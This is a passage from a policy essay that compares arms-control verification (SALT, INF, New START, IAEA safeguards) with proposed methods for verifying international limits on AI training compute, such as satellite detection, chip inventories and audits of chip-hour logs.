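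The commission nevertheless settled quite a few disputes in the 1970s. In 1973 the United States noticed the Soviets building silos of a new design, which would have been a violation if they were for missiles. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control. Later intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. American monitors also saw signs that a radar from the SA-5 air-defence system was tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which might have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviets denied any violation, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards.

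A case from 1976 came closer to enforcement. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and it was late with 41. It admitted this before the Americans could raise it. The Americans then demanded that no more of the replacement submarines begin sea trials until the work was done. The Soviet Union accepted this small penalty and finished dismantling the launchers on the new schedule.

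According to an official American history reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, every case the United States had raised ended with the activity stopping or with information that allayed the concern. The administration had reason to present the record favourably in 1979, because it was asking the Senate to approve a further treaty, SALT II. But Graybeal, who had left office and was testifying in a closed session, also called the commission effective. He thought the commission's privacy helped because the two sides could clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation.

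Most of these disputes fit Chayes and Chayes's account, in which states fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous or harder to carry out than expected. The Soviet Union gave up little by explaining what a silo was for or switching off a radar.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviets were building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) dates the start of construction to about 1979, which implies that the radar went undetected for roughly four years. The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, it clearly violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that the treaty's rule on early-warning radars did not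 mention.

Few American specialists seem to have believed this, including some who wanted to save the treaty. In 1984 Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation to the SALT talks, and three other prominent former officials said the radar violated the treaty's express language, according to a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Radar Violation*. Pike and Rich (1984), in a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, treated the radar as an isolated problem that the two governments could resolve by negotiation.

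Soviet officials also knew that the radar broke the treaty. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviet Union took almost three more years to admit this publicly, and in that time the two sides argued largely about terms for resolving the dispute. The Soviets complained of American radars in Greenland and England and offered to turn their own station into a space research centre. The United States demanded that they dismantle it. The American delegation to the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988 had instructions, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, not to negotiate over outstanding violations.

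That meeting broke up without a settlement. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States then said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood, and that it might declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The Soviets stopped construction in October. A year later, on 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty and that the government would dismantle it.

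Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders. The Harvard Crimson (1989) reported his claim that Mikhail Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish the violation. His account is hard to accept in full, because Katayev's note shows that Katayev had reached the same conclusion less than two years after Gorbachev took power.

In this case the United States monitored Soviet compliance, judged it and punished the violation, mainly by refusing to conclude the next treaty on strategic weapons. The radar also hurt the Soviets by strengthening the argument in Washington for an American missile defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. It is difficult to tell how much this pressure achieved, because Gorbachev was changing Soviet foreign policy in many other ways at the time.

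The delay did little military harm because the Soviets never finished the radar or put it into operation. With the same delays, inspectors would discover a forbidden AI training run in its fourth year and get a confession in its tenth, long after the developer had finished and copied the model.

A central authority would probably have helped with only part of the radar dispute. Inspectors with access to the equipment might have established the radar's purpose by 1984 or 1985. But officials on both sides knew the relevant facts by the end of 1986, and the radar was still standing in 1989. A binding judgement would have embarrassed the Soviet government and perhaps shortened the dispute, but someone would still have had to give the government a reason to demolish the station.

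### Encrypted telemetry

The radar violation was visible by satellite, but the other long dispute was about a loss of evidence from missile tests. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry (measurements such as its speed and engine status) to engineers on the ground. The other side's listening posts could record these signals, and analysts could use them to estimate how heavy a payload the missile could carry.

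These estimates became more important as the limits became more detailed. SALT II, signed in 1979, defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver), which closed the gap that had allowed the SS-19. Photographs of a silo show neither figure, so the treaty prohibited encrypting telemetry where this impeded verification and allowed it otherwise. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments said for some years that they would observe its limits.

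In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that Soviet encryption violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984), and his administration repeated the finding a year later. According to a press report in the CIA Reading Room, American diplomats in Geneva raised the encryption as a "serious obstacle" to new agreements, and the United States normally had no other source of the data for three new Soviet missiles. However, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) claimed that most arms-control experts disputed the administration's conclusions on encryption and on the radar.

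The rule was hard to apply because, to show that encryption impeded verification, the United States would have had to explain which signals it needed, and so reveal which ones it could intercept. Graybeal had told the senators that protecting intelligence sources was critical in deciding how to raise any issue. The commission never resolved the matter. In May 1986 the Reagan administration stopped observing the SALT limits, partly because of unresolved compliance disputes like this one. This was the retaliation in kind that the repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts, but it ended limits that had constrained the Soviet Union too.

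### What satellites can see of AI

A compute cap would pose a different problem, because the objects to be counted are smaller than silos and most of them have lawful uses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

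- preventing escape, which means making sure that chips in monitored facilities do not break the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that newly made chips go to monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Satellites help mainly with finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten ask, for each sub-problem, how small a facility can get before the available methods fail, and conclude that detection of hidden capacity fails first. Monitors inside a declared site can check each chip however low the threshold is, and new chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies can make advanced ones. But the smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more ordinary buildings there are to confuse it with.

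The most distinctive external feature of a data centre is its cooling equipment. For each size of site, the table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of this equipment and how long a training run would take there, calculated with the formula and assumptions used earlier for H100 chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
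| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. This is quite good for enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a site too small to find would need more than nine months to reach it. It is nearly useless for a ceiling of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building would reach in a month. Outright ceilings in the proposals they review range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If computing requirements halved every year, as in the earlier example, even a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to fall to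 10²⁴ within seven years. A developer could also divide a run among several small sites, and techniques for training over slow connections are making this easier.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, combined satellite pictures with permits and company documents to locate facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Monitors could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner doesn't reveal which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a 10,000-chip site.

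Koopmanschap and Barten list several limits to their analysis. The 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research, a classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not investigated deliberate concealment enough. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They leave out consumer graphics chips, ordinary processors, and legal and commercial obstacles. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what should happen after someone detects a violation, both of which matter a good deal for the choice between a central authority and looser arrangements.

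### A building and what it computes

Even a perfect satellite could show only the outside of a data centre. An analyst can use the size of the cooling plant and the heat it gives off to estimate how many chips are inside and how heavily they are being used. This gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done. It does not show what the chips were computing, because every task turns electricity into heat and the operator can switch tasks without changing anything outside.

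A new silo, by contrast, was itself the violation. Negotiators could copy the 1972 approach and prohibit something visible, such as any undeclared data centre above 10 MW, and satellites could support such a rule fairly well. But silos have no civilian use, whereas a low limit on the size of all data centres would stop much harmless business. In 2023 the world already had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If states let large sites operate, they need evidence from inside those sites.

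Other remote sources reveal little more about what a data centre is computing. Electricity records can show a large constant load, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too, and the monitor needs the utility's cooperation. Intercepted network traffic might reveal more, but data centres encrypt their traffic for ordinary commercial reasons. A ban on concealment modelled on the ABM Treaty would therefore repeat the telemetry problem, with states arguing over how much encryption is normal security and how much impedes verification.

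Koopmanschap and Barten propose checks for declared sites that go well beyond national technical means. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least at first, supplemented by tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and networking, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. As a last resort, the inspectors could shut the facility down. Satellites could check a complete shutdown better than any other rule on use, because a large site stops giving off heat when it is switched off. A total pause at known sites might therefore need fewer inspectors than a cap that lets them keep working, though it would also stop lawful work.

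## INF and New START: rivals inspecting each other

Satellites can count missile silos but cannot identify a missile inside a closed canister. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore sent their own officials to inspect each other's bases and factories, with no international staff. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in 1987, was the first to work this way. The last was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026.

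### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. An official inspection history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. American inspectors watched the destruction of every Soviet missile.

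Making sure that nobody was building replacements was harder. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was also slightly longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87.

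The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, describes the solution. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans lived at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The United States was not assembling a lookalike missile, so the Soviets got a plant to watch mainly for reciprocity. The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and checked what came out of the gates, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk they could weigh, measure and image any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look into its open canister.

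Opening eight canisters a year would not reliably catch one smuggled missile. If the plant shipped 100 missiles a year and one was an SS-20, the inspectors would have an 8 per cent chance of finding it. If 20 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be 84 per cent. American officials accepted odds of this kind. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting any militarily meaningful deployment (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

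The imaging machine, an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute at Votkinsk. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way it stored data on magnetic tape. On 9 March they announced they would remove a missile from the American compound without a scan, and two more followed the same day. The American commander had his inspectors look inside the first canister and measure the other two railcars by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

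The two governments settled this dispute in only a month, without a referee. They had a reason to hurry because they hoped to sign two further arms agreements that year. Podvig and Woolf similarly conclude from their cases that joint commissions work best when both parties want to avoid a political quarrel.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had provided, but the ban on the missiles continued. By 2013 at the latest, the United States was complaining that Russia was violating the treaty with what Podvig and Woolf identify as a ground-launched cruise missile. The two countries never resolved the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Inspectors might have missed the missile anyway if Russia had kept it away from declared sites. But the CargoScan experts had a machine and a railcar in front of them, whereas by 2013 the treaty no longer gave either government the right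 to inspect.

The INF Treaty nevertheless counts against the claim that hard security needs a central authority. It was binding, it concerned nuclear weapons, and it met the test of depth that Downs and colleagues propose, because it required much more than the parties would have done without it. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, cut the warheads on those weapons by nearly half and, like INF, had no international staff. Podvig and Woolf caution that most experts think relations improved first and the treaties followed. On that reading, two rivals can inspect each other without a central authority when they are already becoming less hostile, which may not be when they most need a limit.

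### A New START inspection, step by step

New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties first exchanged data on the number, location and technical characteristics of their weapons, then updated it every six months. Inspectors relied on this data for specific claims to check.

Between updates, each side notified the other of movements, missile launches and changes to the data. They exchanged over 2,200 notifications in little more than a year, according to the U.S. State Department. They also displayed new types of weapon so that inspectors would recognise them later.

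The inspecting side then chose a site. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. Inspectors went to the bases at short notice, so the host had little time to rearrange anything.

At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, counted its warheads and compared the count with the database. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned how many there were without seeing the design. The host could not know which missile they would choose, so it risked being caught if it had loaded extra warheads.

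If something did not match, either government could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had no power to rule on it. Each government analysed the evidence and judged compliance for itself.

In New START's first year, each side used all 18 of its inspections. By October of the second year, the Americans had made 14 and the Russians 12, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Full quotas for both sides over nine years would total 324 inspections. START had allowed each side 28 short-notice visits a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the New START visits were more far-reaching and collected all the information the new treaty required.

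The treaty also simplified the rules on telemetry, the missile-test data that had caused trouble under SALT II. The two countries agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, so they didn't have to argue about which signals the other side needed.

New START demanded less than the INF Treaty. In March 2012 the United States declared 1,737 warheads and Russia 1,492, so Russia was already under the limit almost six years before the deadline. The good early compliance record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems from the inspection figures.

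### How New START ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia also halted the data exchanges, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, each side therefore relied on what it could see from outside, much as under SALT.

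New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the parties had already used. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

At first, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start talks on a replacement quickly, and the two militaries agreed to reopen a high-level channel. But by August the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject at all, according to a source quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

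On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. So nothing has replaced New START, and the United States and Russia have no binding limit on their arsenals, no inspections and no exchange of data.

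Either party could have ended the system alone at any time, by withdrawing, as the United States did from the INF Treaty, by keeping inspectors out, as Russia did, or by declining to agree on a successor. The immediate penalty was that the other side would probably stop opening its own sites. That penalty deters a government only while it values what its inspectors see or fears what the other side might build without the limit.

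### Counting chips

Two rivals could copy much of this procedure for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the methods, starting with how to locate AI chips. Each state would declare its chips, and the other's inspectors would visit to count them and set up cameras to confirm that none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper compares these visits to START inspections and adds that inspectors could examine the chips for tampering. States could start almost at once if they had access to the buildings.

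The inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code, the data or the trained model. A host that wanted to keep its layout secret could cover parts of it, as Russia and the United States covered warheads. But there are far more chips than missiles. Inspectors could not examine 100,000 chips one by one on a short visit, so they would have to choose racks at random and rely on cameras for the rest.

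Chips could also report their own location. A chip responds to signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This reveals only a rough location and requires no visit. But each chip signs its responses with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another machine respond from the declared site. Scher and Thiergart think preventing this would probably require better tamper protection than chips now have.

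Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is less optimistic about declarations. She rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low because they need a central body with the power to demand them from companies. New START suggests that inventories don't need such a body, since each government could require the lists from its own companies by domestic law and then exchange them with other governments. Krawec's point about confidentiality is stronger, since a developer may be more willing to give an inventory to a body that keeps it private than to a rival government.

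Companies also run data centres abroad, so a data centre's owner and its site may be under different governments. The INF Treaty had a similar problem with American and Soviet missiles on allied soil. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections there needed the consent of the host countries, which were not parties to the treaty. An American-Chinese agreement would also need the consent of any third country that hosted a large data centre it covered.

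### Checking what the chips do

Neither a chip count nor a satellite picture shows what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This is compatible with MIRI's claim that inspections could start almost immediately, because that claim is about where the chips are.

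The methods differ in how ready they are and in how much the host has to reveal.

| Method | Readiness | What the host reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Hardware and layout |
| Power and network measurement | Usable now for rough estimates | Patterns of activity |
| Limits on network bandwidth | Small changes to existing equipment | Wiring and traffic volume |
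| Re-running declared work | Needs a jointly trusted data centre | Code and data, but only inside that data centre |
| Monitoring processors attached to chips | Under two years to design and test one version | The result of a check, if the design works |
| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Amount of computing |

Power and network measurements are the least intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using them with measurements from the chips have recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. But those operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like at that site. The host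 would then have to expose some of what the method was meant to protect.

Bandwidth limits look more promising. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange large sets of numbers, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. If the outside link carried one megabyte a second, it could send about a million characters of plain text every second, but one full set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than 11 days. A group training alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

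This resembles the arrangement at Votkinsk, where the inspectors controlled the gates and never entered the factory. The limit would not support a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because one group could reach that in under eight months. Methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit, and it would also obstruct any lawful work that needs many chips at once.

### Accounting for chip-hours

At sites that do need fast connections, the operator could instead log what each chip does, and inspectors could check the logs. The site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors who account for a quarter of them have ruled out a complete run there within the year. At a site with 100,000 chips, they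 would have to account for about 92 per cent.

Unexplained hours at different sites add up if the sites can train together. A country with 5 million chips would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of their time. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge it is hard to show that too little unverified time remains, and credit forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues with progress on this.

Inspectors would not have to repeat all the declared work to check it. They could choose logged jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. If a fraction f of the logged work is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false entry is

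1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The operator of a 100,000-chip site would have to falsify about 8 per cent of one year's logs to hide a forbidden run, and 40 checks would catch this with a probability of 96 per cent. For the country with 5 million chips, that share falls to about 0.16 per cent, and inspectors would need some 1,900 checks for a probability of 95 per cent, which is still a tiny share of the work. The calculation assumes that the logs cover every chip, that the jobs are of equal size and that a re-run always exposes a false entry. Honest operators will also lose some records, so the parties would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

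Re-running a job requires its code and data, which a developer wants to keep from a rival. The proposed solution is a data centre that both states trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. Harack and colleagues pair such a data centre with single-purpose verification hardware inside ordinary data centres. The hardware could record evidence of what the chips did, and the joint data centre could examine it and release only a verdict.

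The two governments would do some of this checking with secure enclosures. One kind, a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without showing the data to either side. Both governments would approve the program in advance. They could also use the enclosure to confirm that a model under test is the same one the developer deploys. Nvidia already sells a version, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

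Another kind of enclosure surrounds a separate processor that monitors the AI chip. The processor might save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier could compare with the declared work, or restrict which other chips it can communicate with. If someone opens the enclosure, it can destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips. Meters built into new chips would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives estimates of up to eight years and warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then. The paper would accept hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since no design is likely to be tamper-proof.

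Each government would still worry that the other had hidden something in the verification equipment. They might buy more machines than they need and let each side take apart a random sample, much as inspectors at Votkinsk chose which canister to open. They could still disagree about what the equipment should record. The Soviets had accepted imaging in principle but objected to what CargoScan recorded, and CargoScan was much simpler than a data centre.

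Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that training works well across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that secret work too. Their five-year estimate is therefore more cautious than it looks, though it depends on governments making a serious effort. Even then, they expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable, because no army wants a rival to examine the systems it fights with.

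Until the hardware is ready, inspectors would have to rely on access. They could count chips, watch doors, restrict cables and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart note that interviews and whistleblower programmes have strong precedents and can verify many kinds of claim. They think more access can often make up for missing technology, but this makes secrets hardest to protect in the first years of an agreement, when the parties trust each other least.

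### What a third-party staff would add

An outside staff would have the clearest advantage in a larger agreement. New START's quota allows each of the two countries 18 inspections a year, for a total of 36. If ten countries each inspected every other one 18 times a year, they would make 1,620 inspections, and each would receive 162. An outside staff that visited each country 18 times would make 180. An agreement that began with the United States and China would soon have to cover other countries.

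Outside staff could also run the joint data centre. Third countries might have to decide whether to cut off a violator's chip supply, and they would trust the staff's findings more than a rival's claims.

Inspectors from neutral countries would still need permission to enter. Putin's stated reason for suspending New START was that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites during its confrontation with Washington and NATO. Neutral inspectors would have removed that objection, but he might have raised another.

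## The IAEA: a central inspectorate that cannot punish

The IAEA already employs neutral inspectors from many countries, who check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency dates from 1957, but most of its inspection rights rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons and are largely exempt from inspections. Each voluntarily lets the agency inspect some civilian sites.

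The IAEA therefore has little experience of policing the strongest states. A compute cap would require such policing, because it would have to bind the United States and China first.

### How safeguards work

The agency's inspections, called safeguards, begin with each state declaring its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. The original rule let a state submit a new plant's design as late as 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. A revised rule requires the design as soon as the government decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran.

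The state and its operators then keep accounts of the material, much as a bank does with money. For each plant and period, the inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and ends with 542 is missing 8 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb. This accounting works well for objects inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but less well for liquids and powders, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth.

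Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. During a visit, they compare the operator's records with what they find, check the seals, review the camera footage and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A laboratory can find microscopic uranium particles in the dust and measure their enrichment.

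The agency also defines how much diverted material it aims to detect and how quickly. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The "detection-time goal" is the longest the agency should take to detect a diversion, and it depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection-time goal |
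| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

If the inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has complied. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a survey of five security agreements by Akash Wasil and colleagues. The agency's own penalties are slight. It can withdraw technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges.

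Stronger measures have to come from the UN Security Council. Article XII.C of the agency's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but the Board has considerable discretion over when to do so, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. A binding Council decision then needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are the same states that the NPT exempts.

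This system took a long time to build. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The standard agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a state, came about thirteen years after the agency's founding. An AI inspectorate could hardly take that long. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, released four years earlier.

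### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors found nothing seriously wrong at its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad that inspectors had visited about twice a year, entering only the declared buildings. The standard agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had never insisted on one at an undeclared site.

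American intelligence had also missed much of the programme. Analysts did not recognise the purpose of a plant at Tarmiya, which enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

The discoveries of 1991 depended on a defector who described the electromagnets, intelligence from several governments, and ceasefire terms that let inspectors search undeclared sites. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July. The Security Council demanded unrestricted access, and inspectors then oversaw the destruction of the programme. Here the central authority had force behind it, but Iraq had just lost a war and was already under sanctions.

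The agency's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. Until then inspectors had mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and the protocol was meant to help them check whether it left anything out. States can choose whether to accept the protocol, but those that do must declare more, including their manufacture of centrifuges, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice.

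An AI inspectorate that only counted chips in declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's mistake of the 1980s, when it inspected only declared sites and missed Iraq's uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden AI sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, which such an inspectorate would also miss.

Iraq also showed that a state that wants to punish another can disregard an inspectorate's judgement. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and by March 2003 had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and they found no such programme either.

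### North Korea's refusal

In North Korea the inspectors did detect the problem. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Separated plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so the agency's laboratories could use the proportion of americium in samples to work out when the separation took place. The results indicated several separations over about three years, so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it declared.

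American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. Further samples from them might have settled the matter, so in February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze.

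That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Council again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, thirteen years after the first referral. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that year.

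The IAEA and American satellites detected this violation and the Board judged it within weeks, so neither a lack of evidence nor a slow verdict explains the outcome. Only the United States achieved much, through a bilateral deal. A stronger inspectorate would have made little difference unless China had also been willing to pressure its neighbour.

### Iran from 2002 to the return of sanctions

An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when Iran did not comply, passed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for the sanctions. This is the closest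 the system has come to working as its designers intended, though the referral came about three and a half years after the disclosure.

The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal with six powers. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to allow extensive inspections, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the terms. The Trump administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's programme enough and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. As in Iraq in 2003, the United States acted on its own judgement rather than the inspectors' findings.

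Iran complied for a while, then began to exceed the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA had verified all but 8 kilograms of the enriched uranium.

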